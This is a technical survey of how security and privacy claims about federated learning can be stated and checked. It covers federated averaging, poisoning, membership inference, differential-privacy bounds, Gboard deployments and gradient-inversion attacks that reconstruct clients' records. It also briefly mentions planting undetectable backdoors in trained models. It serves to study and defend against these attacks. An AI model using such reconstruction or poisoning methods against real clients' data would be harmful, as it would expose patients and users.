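# Verifying Security and Privacy Properties of Federated and Collaborative Learning

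## Training a shared model, and what it means to verify it

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each one improves it a little on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. The server then combines these updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were at Google and wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it all to a data centre. Medicine has a similar problem. Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that there may be many patients in total, but their records are spread across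 many separate health systems and are hard to combine.

According to *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent privacy authority, federated learning is attractive because raw data stays at its source, which mitigates the privacy risk. Some risk remains, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) calls basic federated learning "an incomplete privacy story" because both a single update and the combined result can reveal private data. The server also cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot tell whether a client trained on honest records or on records invented to damage the model, which is called poisoning. The questions are therefore which guarantees against leaks and poisoning anyone can give, and how a person who does not trust the parties could check them.

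### One round of federated averaging

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, splits a training round into five steps. The server selects available clients, which for phones usually means those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. It sends them the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects and combines the results, then updates the shared model.

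In federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, the server combines the results by taking a weighted mean:

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters client k ends up with, nₖ for the number of training examples it holds, and n for the total across the clients in the round.

Suppose three hospitals want to predict how many days a patient will stay, using a model that predicts the same number, w, for every patient. Hospital A has 10 records with an average stay of 5 days, B has 30 with an average of 2, and C has 60 with an average of 1.5. The shared model starts at w = 1. Each hospital takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, which at a step size of 0.5 moves w halfway to its own average. The step gives w = 3 at A, 1.5 at B and 1.25 at C. The server averages these values, weighting each by the hospital's share of the records, and gets 0.1 ×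 3 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1.5. The next round gives 1.75, and later rounds approach 2, the average over all 100 records, though no record has left its hospital.

Real clients usually take many steps before they report. The designer chooses the fraction of clients that joins each round, the number of passes each client makes over its data, and the batch size. McMahan and colleagues had clients do more work locally, which cut communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient at every step.

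Both weaknesses appear in the toy version. The server knows that A started from 1 with a step size of 0.5 and returned 3, so it can work out that A's average is 1 + 2/0.5 = 5 days. If A held only one record, the server would learn that record's value. McMahan and colleagues noted from the start that, for a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. A can also poison the shared model by sending 103 instead of 3, which moves it to 11.5. Nothing in the formula prevents this. The server also has to trust A's report of how many records it holds.

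### Phones, institutions and peers

How much one bad client matters depends on what the clients are. Researchers call learning cross-device when the clients are phones or similar devices, and cross-silo when they are organisations. Avent and colleagues put cross-device learning at up to ten billion clients and cross-silo learning at 2 to 100. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) likewise puts the number of organisations "within a hundred". Phones are available only some of the time, and in a typical round 5% or more of them drop out. A hospital is nearly always available, takes part in every round and can keep information from the previous round.

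Google's keyboard, Gboard, gives an idea of the scale. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that training a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. Over 38 days, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed, which works out at a little over two contributions per device. A lone malicious phone therefore gets a tiny share of the vote a couple of times. A malicious hospital among ten may get a tenth of it in every round, and can adjust its attack as it goes. (An attacker who controls thousands of phones is back in the hospital's position.)

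That Gboard system has since been replaced. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it to protected server hardware, which can prove what program it is running and computes the gradients. The new system would hardly count as federated learning under the definition that Avent and colleagues gave in 2019, which requires that raw data never leave the client. Daly, Eichner and colleagues had already proposed another definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), based on the client's control over its data and over the programs that may process it. Most of the theory still describes the classic arrangement, in which clients compute the updates.

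Some designs drop the server. In peer-to-peer training, each client takes a local step, swaps models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives, until all the local models agree. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, tested the frequent claim that this protects privacy because no central party sees everything, and found the reverse. A neighbour receives individual updates that only the server would otherwise see, so any participant can gain a server's powers. Simulations and attacks in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) favour peer-to-peer training, particularly where nobody fully trusts the server. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) makes the case for a family of protocols, based on distributed optimisation,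 whose privacy few had examined. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whom the client fears, since removing the server removes the one party that saw every update but lets each neighbour see some of them.

### Who might attack

With a central server there are four adversaries to keep apart. The literature also calls a malicious client "Byzantine", and a curious server "honest-but-curious".

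| Adversary | What it sees | What it can do | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | The shared model, in each round it joins | Send anything, and collude with other clients | A sends 103 and drags the model to 11.5 |
| Curious server | Every message from every client | Store and analyse the messages, while following the protocol | Works out A's average stay |
| Malicious server | Every message from every client | Also alter the model, choose who takes part, add fake clients or skip a promised step | Puts A in a round with two fake hospitals |
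| Outsider | The finished model | Query it or, with a copy, study its parameters | Sees a number close to 2 |

A client can spy on other clients as well as poison the model. Hospital A knows that the model went from 1 to 1.5 and that it contributed 0.2 of that change, so B and C together contributed 0.3. If only one other hospital were in the round, A could work out that hospital's result exactly.

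Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, protects against a curious server but can fail against a malicious one. The curious server stands for an attacker who can read and keep whatever arrives but cannot deploy new code, as Daly and colleagues explained in 2024. A malicious server can fill the round with clients it created, whose updates it knows, and subtract those updates from the sum. Daly and colleagues called a scalable defence against this an open problem. A malicious server can also poison the model more easily than any client can.

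### Why the whole training process matters

The best-known verification problem in machine learning is checking whether a trained classifier gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given picture. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe several systems that check this. The model stays fixed, and only the input varies.

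Poisoning needs a different statement. Let T be the training procedure and D the data of all the clients. The desired guarantee is that, for every D′ that differs from D in at most m clients' data, the model T(D′) gives the picture the same label as T(D) does. Each D′ now yields a different model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such a guarantee requires reasoning over the entire training process.

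The hospital example shows why. Suppose the server shrinks any update larger than 2 to size 2. Hospital A's honest update was +2, but a malicious A can send −2, and the first round then ends at 1.1 instead of 1.5, a gap of 0.4. In the second round, B and C start from 1.1 and pull the model part of the way back up, while A pushes it down again. The round ends at 1.155 instead of the 1.75 that honest training would have given, so the gap has grown to 0.595. Nobody could calculate this gap by doubling the first one or by inspecting the final model, because the effect of each message depends on all the messages before it.

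A malicious client also reads the shared model before deciding what to send next, so a guarantee has to hold for every sequence of messages that any strategy might produce, and for different sets of participants. Differential privacy bounds how much one person's data can change the probabilities of the outcomes. Because it compares what would happen with two different datasets, examining a single finished model can't show whether it holds.

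Examining a trained model will not always reveal poisoning. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, cite a theoretical result showing that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that only a chosen trigger sets off, so that no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. They therefore call for evidence of how the model was produced.

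### The parts of a claim

The claim "this system is private" is too imprecise to verify. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* describes classical formal verification as showing that a system M in an environment E satisfies a property P. For learned models, Wing adds the data, D, and asks what P should range over. Federated learning adds hostile people to the environment, and a claim should specify them separately. A usable claim has five parts: the system, the adversary, the property, the assumptions and the evidence.

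In the older Gboard training, Google launched more than thirty language models with differential privacy at values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69 (a smaller ε means a tighter bound), according to Daly and colleagues in 2024. The system trains models on phones, and a server adds random noise to the combined updates. The adversary is someone who studies the released model. The property is the bound ε, which covers everything one device contributes. The claim assumes that the server adds the noise. The evidence is a mathematical proof about the algorithm and a count of how often a device could have taken part. If the adversary is instead a malicious server, the claim no longer holds, because that server can leave out the noise. Phone owners could not have noticed, because they had no way to verify what the server ran in the old system, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge in 2026.

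So one system can have different privacy guarantees against different parties. Avent and colleagues imagine a guarantee of ε against the server's administrator and a stronger one, with a smaller ε, against analysts who see only results. The guarantee against the administrator might hold only while the administrator controls less than a certain fraction of the clients, and weaken beyond it.

Rizzini and colleagues define the evidence precisely for a single training run. They assume a log that parties can add to but not delete from, which records who submitted what, which submissions the server admitted, how it combined them and what model came out. A claim is a yes-or-no statement about that log, and a checking procedure uses the evidence to accept or reject it. It also matters who can run the check: the server alone, the participants, an appointed auditor or the public. Seven such integrity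 claims, four about clients and three about the server, cover the systems they surveyed.

### Four things one can verify

The word "verified" can apply to the algorithm on paper, the code, one training run or the finished model, and a result about one does not carry over to the next. A theorem about the algorithm usually assumes exact real numbers and perfect random noise. A code reviewer checks whether the program does what the algorithm prescribes on a computer, which has neither. Verifying a run means establishing that particular parties executed that code at a particular time on the data they had declared. Verifying the finished model can mean testing its accuracy or its behaviour on altered inputs.

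Problems tend to arise from what a check does not cover. Hardware can confirm that a particular program is running, but Avent and colleagues warn that somebody still has to show that the program protects privacy. A training run can follow every rule and still produce a poisoned model if its records were poisoned. Rizzini and colleagues observe that anyone can make up a vector of the permitted size, so a client whose update passes a size check may never have trained.

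### Soundness, completeness and kinds of evidence

Sosnin and colleagues call a checking method sound if it declares a property true only when it is true, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it is true. Methods often give up completeness to save computation. For example, with updates limited to size 2, hospital A can shift the first round's result by at most 0.4. A cruder calculation, which uses the largest weight, 0.6, regardless of which hospital is malicious, gives a bound of 2.4. Both bounds are sound. But if A is the only suspect and the shift must stay below 1, the first bound confirms that it does, while the second is too loose to settle the question.

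Cryptographers also use the terms "complete" and "sound", but define them with probabilities. A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a correct result almost always convinces the checker. It is sound if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of getting a false result accepted.

Goodfellow and Papernot point out that an engineer who finds n failures through testing knows only that there are at least n, whereas security requires assurance that there are at most n. A successful attack is good evidence of a leak, but an attack may fail just because it is weak.

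Work on federated learning repeatedly uses four kinds of evidence. A proof derives a claim from stated assumptions, and can be a theorem about an algorithm or a cryptographic proof about one run. A certificate is a computed guarantee that is always correct when its assumptions hold, though the computation may fail to confirm a property that is true. An audit attacks a training run and uses the attack's success to compute a statistical lower bound on the true privacy loss ε. An attestation is a statement, signed by protected hardware, that identifies the program the hardware is running.

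## Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. This is the least a model can reveal about someone, but it can still be sensitive. If several hospitals train a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in the data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Larger leaks usually imply this one, since an attacker who can reconstruct a record can also recognise it as a member. A limit on membership inference therefore also limits other attacks.

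### The membership game

*Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, a study of why models leak, defines the attack as a game, and its version has four steps:

1. The trainer draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer tosses a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set, and on tails they draw a fresh one from the population.
3. The attacker receives this record and the model, and also knows n and how records are distributed in the population.
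4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. The attacker's advantage is TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect inference. An attacker who says "member" for 70% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.3, and guesses right 65% of the time if there are equal numbers of members and non-members.

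Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. In a simple membership inference attack, the attacker computes the model's error on a record and infers that the record was in the training set if the error falls below a threshold.

Guarantees have to hold against better-informed attackers. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger version of the game, in which the attacker knows every training record except one and has two candidates for the last. In the hospital example, the model is the average stay over 100 records, which is 2 days. An attacker who knows 99 of the records can multiply 2 by 100 and subtract the 99 known stays to get the last one. If the two candidates stayed for different lengths of time, this attacker always wins, even though the model is a single number, and preventing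 this requires randomness in the training.

### The definition and what follows from it

In the formal definition of differential privacy, T is a randomised training procedure, and two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one unit, such as one record. T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set O of possible models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ O] + δ

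The probabilities come only from the randomness of training, so the guarantee holds whatever the data are and whatever the attacker knows. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 8, the factor is 2,981. The δ allows small violations of this bound. It must be well below 1/n, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

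The limit on membership inference takes two steps to derive. Whatever the attacker's method, there is some set O of models that lead them to say "member". If the record was in the data, they say so with probability Pr[T(D) ∈ O], which is the TPR. If it was not, they say so with probability Pr[T(D′) ∈ O], the FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

which *That which we call private* (2019) states as a proposition about any test for a record's presence. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, and for the set of models that lead the attacker to say "non-member". This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and solving for TPR − FPR gives the bound that Humphries and colleagues proved:

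advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ close to zero, the numbers are as follows.

| ε | Largest TPR when FPR is 1% | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

Older bounds were looser. The one in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, e^ε − 1, reaches 1 at ε = 0.69 and is useless for larger ε. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some cases reach the bound given by the formula above, so it cannot be tightened. One is randomised response, in which a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise lies. At ε = 1 they tell the truth 73% of the time and lie 27%, and the difference, 0.46, equals the bound.

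A proof that an algorithm has ε = 8 can therefore be correct and still rule out almost no membership inference attacks. Yet in the Google Research talk *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu reports that practitioners consider ε = 10 "reasonable" and ε = 1 strong when δ is small. At ε = 10, the formula allows an advantage of up to 0.9999.

### Why one ε can overstate the risk

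Part of the explanation is that a single pair (ε, δ) is a poor summary of most training algorithms. An algorithm that adds Gaussian noise (noise drawn from a bell curve) satisfies a different ε for every δ, and together these pairs restrict an attacker much more than any one of them does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych et al., 2025) calculates the difference for an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At an FPR of 10%, that pair alone allows a TPR above 99.9%, while all the pairs together allow at most 61%.

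They propose reporting a different number, μ. An algorithm has μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting a record's presence is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, then

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), and advantage ≤ 2Φ(μ/2) − 1

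The classifier has μ = 1.57, so the largest advantage is 0.57 instead of 0.999, which is a real but weak limit. Values of μ are also easier to compare than values of ε. Gomez and colleagues point out that a Gaussian algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even though its ε is larger. But μ helps only if someone has analysed the algorithm in detail. If the only proven guarantee is a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, there may be no finite μ, and the pessimistic table applies.

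Advantage has its own weakness, because it treats all errors alike. Suppose an attacker identifies 2% of members and wrongly accuses 0.01% of non-members. The advantage is only 0.02, but among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the attacker names about 200 members and one non-member, so nearly everyone it names is a member. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage. The inequality for TPR does cover this case, since with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, it limits TPR to at most 0.027% at an FPR of 0.01%.

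### One record or one person

The definition of differential privacy does not specify how neighbouring datasets differ. Under record-level privacy they differ in one training example, and under user-level privacy they differ in all of one client's data.

Take a dialysis patient whose phone holds ten nearly identical records, one for each visit. A record-level guarantee with ε = 0.5 limits what the model reveals about any one visit, and the largest advantage is 0.24. But an attacker who wants to know whether the patient is on dialysis doesn't care which visit gives it away. To get from the dataset with all ten records to the one with none takes ten steps, and each step can multiply the probabilities by another e^0.5. The patient as a whole therefore has only ε = 5, with an advantage of up to 0.99. This is group privacy. For k records, ε becomes kε, and δ grows even faster, to at most k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.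 For Gaussian noise, μ becomes kμ. (With k malicious clients in place of k records, the same argument gives certificates against poisoning.)

A phone user may contribute thousands of examples and may type the same secret many times. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, found that multiplying a record-level ε by the number of examples per user would be impractical, so they designed their algorithm to protect whole users. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google later chose user-level protection for its keyboard too.

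Choosing the unit of privacy is harder when the clients are hospitals. Client-level privacy hides whether a whole hospital took part, which is usually more protection than anyone needs, and with few hospitals the required noise degrades the model too much. Record-level privacy keeps the model usable but protects a patient with many records poorly. The natural unit is the patient, but protecting patients requires each hospital to know which of its records belong to the same person.

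### What happens over many rounds

A model goes through thousands of rounds, and the attacker may see the shared model after each one. Combining the privacy guarantees of these rounds is called composition. The simplest rule is to add them, so 100 rounds at (ε, δ) give (100ε, 100δ). This is always valid, but it greatly overestimates the privacy loss because it ignores that the random effects of separate rounds partly cancel out. For independent Gaussian noise, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values, so 100 rounds with μ = 0.1 have a total μ of 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, each round has an ε of about 0.34. Adding these values would give 34, but the exact ε for the whole run is about 4.4.

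Google usually reports a related number, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Values of ρ add up over rounds, and for Gaussian noise ρ = μ²/2.

Selecting clients at random improves privacy further, because an attacker who does not know who took part in a round learns less from it. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for a population of a million users, with noise as large as the biggest permitted contribution. If each round includes about 1,000 users, ε is 1.17 after one round, only 1.28 after 1,000 rounds, and 8.13 after a million. With about 10,000 users per round, ε is 1.73, 3.06 and 187 after the same numbers of rounds.

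These figures assume that the server picks each user independently at random, which is difficult because phones are often unavailable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, explain that for this reason an earlier production system at Google had no formal guarantee, even though it clipped updates and added noise. They switched to an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random selection. It correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels some of the earlier noise. The guarantee then depends on how often one phone can take part and how many rounds must pass in between, and the system can control both with a timer.

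The post-processing property of differential privacy means that using the finished model in any way does not weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as no one goes back to the data. Gboard's Smart Compose feature, which suggests longer phrases, has the same guarantee as the next-word prediction model because it reuses that model. The property does not cover updates before noise is added, so a server that saw them can still learn from them.

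### Differentially private federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues changed federated averaging in a few places to obtain a user-level guarantee. One round goes as follows:

1. **Select.** The server includes each client with a fixed probability q, independently of the others.
2. **Train and clip.** Each selected client computes its update Δ as usual, then multiplies it by min(1, S/‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length. No update is now longer than S.
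3. **Sum.** The server adds up the updates. It divides by the expected number of clients, not the actual number, since the actual number would itself depend on whether a particular person took part.
4. **Add noise.** To each parameter the server adds Gaussian noise. Measured on the sum, its standard deviation is z·S, where z is called the noise multiplier.
5. **Account.** A program called a privacy accountant updates the total ε for all the rounds so far.

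Clipping limits how far one client can shift the sum. Without that limit, no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide every possible contribution.

In the hospital example, the three updates in the first round were +2, +0.5 and +0.25. If all three hospitals are included with equal weight, and S = 1 and z = 1, hospital A's update shrinks to +1, the sum is 1.75 and the average is 0.58. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.33, more than half of the signal, and this single round already uses up μ = 1. With 6,500 phones and the same settings, the standard deviation would be 0.00015. User-level privacy therefore adds little noise to the average of a large group, but it is close to impractical for three hospitals.

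McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of non-private training by using far more computation. They trained a next-word prediction model on a public dataset with 763,430 users. Without differential privacy, it reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds with 100 users in each. With ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it reached the same accuracy after 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users in each, which took about 60 times the computation. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern on real phones. When they raised clients per round from 500 to 6,500 and the noise multiplier from 0.54 to 7, accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, and the privacy guarantee became much tighter.

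### Who adds the noise

In the algorithm above, the server adds the noise, which is called central differential privacy. In local differential privacy, each client instead adds enough noise to protect itself before it sends anything. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum, which contains all the shares. Suppose that hiding one client takes noise with a standard deviation of σ, and that 10,000 clients take part.

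| Type | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Whom a client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | σ | The server, to keep the updates secret and to add the noise |
| Local | σ | 100σ | Only its own device |
| Distributed | σ/100 | σ | Secure aggregation, and the other clients to add their shares |

Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, which explains the factor of 100 for local noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that local noise makes the results less useful than central noise does.

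The privacy protection from distributed noise weakens gradually as other clients fail to add their share, so it does not fully combine the advantages of both approaches. If half of the clients add nothing, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum drops by a factor of 1.4, and μ rises by the same factor. If a malicious server fills the round with fake clients, the one real client is protected only by its own noise, which has a standard deviation of σ/100.

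Most of the published keyboard figures are for central noise. Xu and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious server. For two of their models they also used secure aggregation, which hid the individual updates but left the server to add the noise. Google's newest system adds central noise inside attested hardware. Cheu and colleagues, who use the same approach for statistics, state that it assumes the hardware's manufacturer does not collude with the company that runs the service.

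### Published values

Gboard's first privacy guarantee for a production model was for Spanish, in February 2022. The 2024 figures below come from *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024), and the newest come from a live test that Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026. All the figures are per device. Where Google published only ρ, the table gives an ε calculated from ρ for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, marked "about". The last column is calculated from μ = √(2ρ).

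| Year | Gboard model | ρ | ε | Largest advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Spanish, next word | 0.81 | about 8.6 | 0.48 | *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* |
| 2023 | US English, next word | 0.25 | about 4.5 | 0.28 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2023 | Portuguese (Portugal), next word | 1.86 | about 13.7 | 0.67 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2024 | English, ranking of suggestions | 0.29 | 4.84 | 0.30 | *A Hassle-free Algorithm* |
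| 2024 | Spanish (Mexico), ranking of suggestions | 1.39 | 11.58 | 0.60 | *A Hassle-free Algorithm* |
| 2026 | English, in production | 0.641 | about 7.5 | 0.43 | Daly and colleagues |
| 2026 | English, new system | 0.215 | about 4.1 | 0.26 | Daly and colleagues |

For the newest model, the upper bound on the attacker's advantage is 0.97 when calculated from ε = 4.1 alone, but 0.26 when calculated from the full analysis of the noise.

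Speakers of less common languages get weaker privacy guarantees because their devices have to take part in training more often. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 830,000 devices were available to train the Portuguese model, compared with about 13 million for US English. Each training round used 6,500 devices.

The new system improved on this by waiting until all the data had arrived before planning the rounds. Across 5,000 rounds, a device took part at most 3 times instead of 8, with at least 1,822 rounds between turns instead of 561. Daly and colleagues tested the resulting model on 3.5 million devices and found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the suggestions.

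Gomez and colleagues calculated μ = 2.70 for the main algorithm of the 2020 US census, which allows a membership inference advantage of up to 0.82. In medicine, *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026), a case study rather than a deployed system, uses ε ≈ 13.4, arguing that ε below 1 typically reduces such predictions to guesswork. Its stated aim is to prevent the server from reconstructing exact inputs. That may be sensible, but ε = 13.4 by itself gives practically no protection against membership inference.

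An ε also means little without its conditions. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) named nine kinds of information that should accompany a guarantee, including δ, the unit of privacy and who adds the noise. In the analytics system of Cheu and colleagues, the unit is a single upload, so a phone that uploads ten times has ten separate guarantees, which combine into a weaker one. In the Gboard table the unit is a device, so someone with two phones has up to twice the listed μ. Xu and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only well-behaved clients and excludes the privacy loss from a modest number of trial runs used to tune the settings.

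### Facts about everyone

Suppose the hospitals' model shows that smokers stay two days longer than other patients. An insurer who knows that someone smokes can then predict a longer stay and raise their premium. This harms the person, but differential privacy does not count it as a leak, because the insurer would have learned the same thing if that person had never been to hospital. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make the same distinction. They hold that a model should reveal patterns that hold for the whole population, and that it violates privacy when it reveals anything more about an individual. Without this distinction, no useful model could count as private. Still, a patient told that a model "reveals nothing about you" may reasonably have expected more protection.

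### Facts about a group

Record-level privacy protects each of Hospital A's ten patients, but it is not designed to hide their average stay of 5 days, and it barely changes the average for larger hospitals. Inferring such facts about a group is called property inference, and only a privacy guarantee that covers the whole hospital limits it.

An attacker can also infer membership from facts about a group. Humphries and colleagues changed the game so that all members come from one hospital and all non-members from others, and the bound on advantage no longer holds. In the extreme case where all n records in a hospital are identical, swapping the hospital changes every record, and the factor e^ε becomes e^(nε). When they trained models on heart-disease records from one of four hospitals, standard attacks did considerably better than when they shuffled the four hospitals' records together. With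 artificially distinct groups, the advantage came close to 1 even at ε = 1.

They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which limits the effect of a single record and did so here. Some of the measured advantage may not be leakage. In one experiment on income data, the attack did well when the training set contained only women and worse than guessing when it contained only men. Women's incomes were easier to predict in that dataset, so an attack that labels well-predicted people as members would tend to label women as members whatever data the model was trained on. The practical warning still applies to federated learning. The names of participating hospitals are often public, and if a model reveals that its data came from a particular clinic, that clinic's patients are exposed as a group.

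### A person whose data others hold

Suppose Alice emails Bob about his recovery from surgery. If the system attributes each email to its sender, a user-level guarantee for Bob covers what he wrote but not Alice's message. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) propose attributing each message to everyone involved. Two datasets are then neighbours if they differ only in the contents of messages that one person sent or received. Under this definition, which they call fixed-graph differential privacy, the model would come out nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email Bob had sent or received.

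The weaker privacy definition used by Ganesh and colleagues does not hide who wrote to whom. A stronger definition, node privacy, compares the data with a version from which one person and all their messages have been removed, but Ganesh and colleagues know of no algorithm for it that would scale to even modest models. Even under the weaker definition, the trainer must limit each person's influence by choosing a set of messages in which nobody appears more than k times. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for all cases, but a simple greedy method did well in the researchers' experiments.

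All this requires someone to know who is involved in each message. In federated learning, copies of a message are on different phones, and the server is not supposed to look at them. If ten people in a group chat all have the same message about Bob, a guarantee for one device has to be extended to ten devices to protect him. For the newest Gboard model, this use of group privacy raises μ from 0.66 to 6.6 and an attacker's largest possible membership inference advantage from 0.26 to 0.999.

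## Reconstruction of training data and secure aggregation

Reconstruction goes further than membership inference because it recovers the training record itself, exactly or nearly. In federated learning, reconstruction usually works best from a single update, which depends on only a few records, whereas a finished model combines the effects of all of them. Differential privacy limits reconstruction by adding noise. Secure aggregation hides individual updates by revealing only their sum, without adding noise.

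### How a gradient reveals a record

Take a network whose first layer is fully connected. Each neuron j in that layer computes z = w·x + b from the record x, with its own weights w and bias b. It passes z on if z is positive, and otherwise passes on zero (a rule known as ReLU). To train, the client needs the derivative of the loss L with respect to every parameter. Writing c for ∂L/∂z, the chain rule gives

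∂L/∂w = c · x, and ∂L/∂b = c

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, c, gives the input x. Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140, and c is 0.3. The hospital sends 18.6 and 42 for the two weights and 0.3 for the bias. The server divides 18.6 and 42 by 0.3 and gets 62 and 140.

This works whenever at least one neuron is active for the patient, so that c is not zero. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) proves that, subject to a technical condition, anyone with the gradient can calculate a single input to a fully connected network in this way. For other kinds of network, attackers usually start from a made-up record and adjust it until its gradient matches the one they observed. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), such attacks have spread from single records to large batches, several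 rounds of updates and language models.

With a batch of records, each neuron's gradient is a sum over the records that activate it. If only one record activates a neuron, the server can recover that record from the neuron's gradient; otherwise it gets a mixture. Attacks that relied only on single-record neurons recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the server had manipulated the model to help. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends these attacks by subtracting recovered records from the mixtures. Suppose neuron 1 is active only for Ann, neuron 2 for Ann and Ben, and neuron 3 for Ann, Ben and Carl. The server recovers Ann's record from neuron 1. Because it knows the model, it can compute everything her record contributed to the gradient and subtract it. Neuron 2's gradient then contains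 only Ben's contribution, and once the server has recovered and subtracted that too, neuron 3's contains only Carl's. A check against the bias gradients confirms each recovered record and supplies its label.

In tests on ImageNet photographs, a server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. A server that also adjusted the first layer recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets. The attack needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU, and clients that send the gradient of a single step. In federated averaging, clients usually take many steps and send the total change, so a simple division no longer returns an exact record. This makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection.

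### A definition of resistance

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, define a guarantee against every possible attack. Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the resulting model and every training record except one, Z. What the attacker already knows about Z takes the form of a probability distribution, called the prior. Let D₋ be the known records and R the attacker's method for turning a model into a guess. A training procedure T is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for that prior if, for every D₋ and every R,

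Pr[ error(Z, R(T(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η ] ≤ γ

So the attacker's probability of guessing the record to within an error of η is at most γ. The output of T can also include all the intermediate gradients, which matches what a server sees in federated learning.

Balle and colleagues call the choice of error function and η a policy question. If the record is a photograph of a car, for example, the number plate may be the only sensitive part. The attack's success should then depend on whether it recovers the right plate, not on how sharp the picture is.

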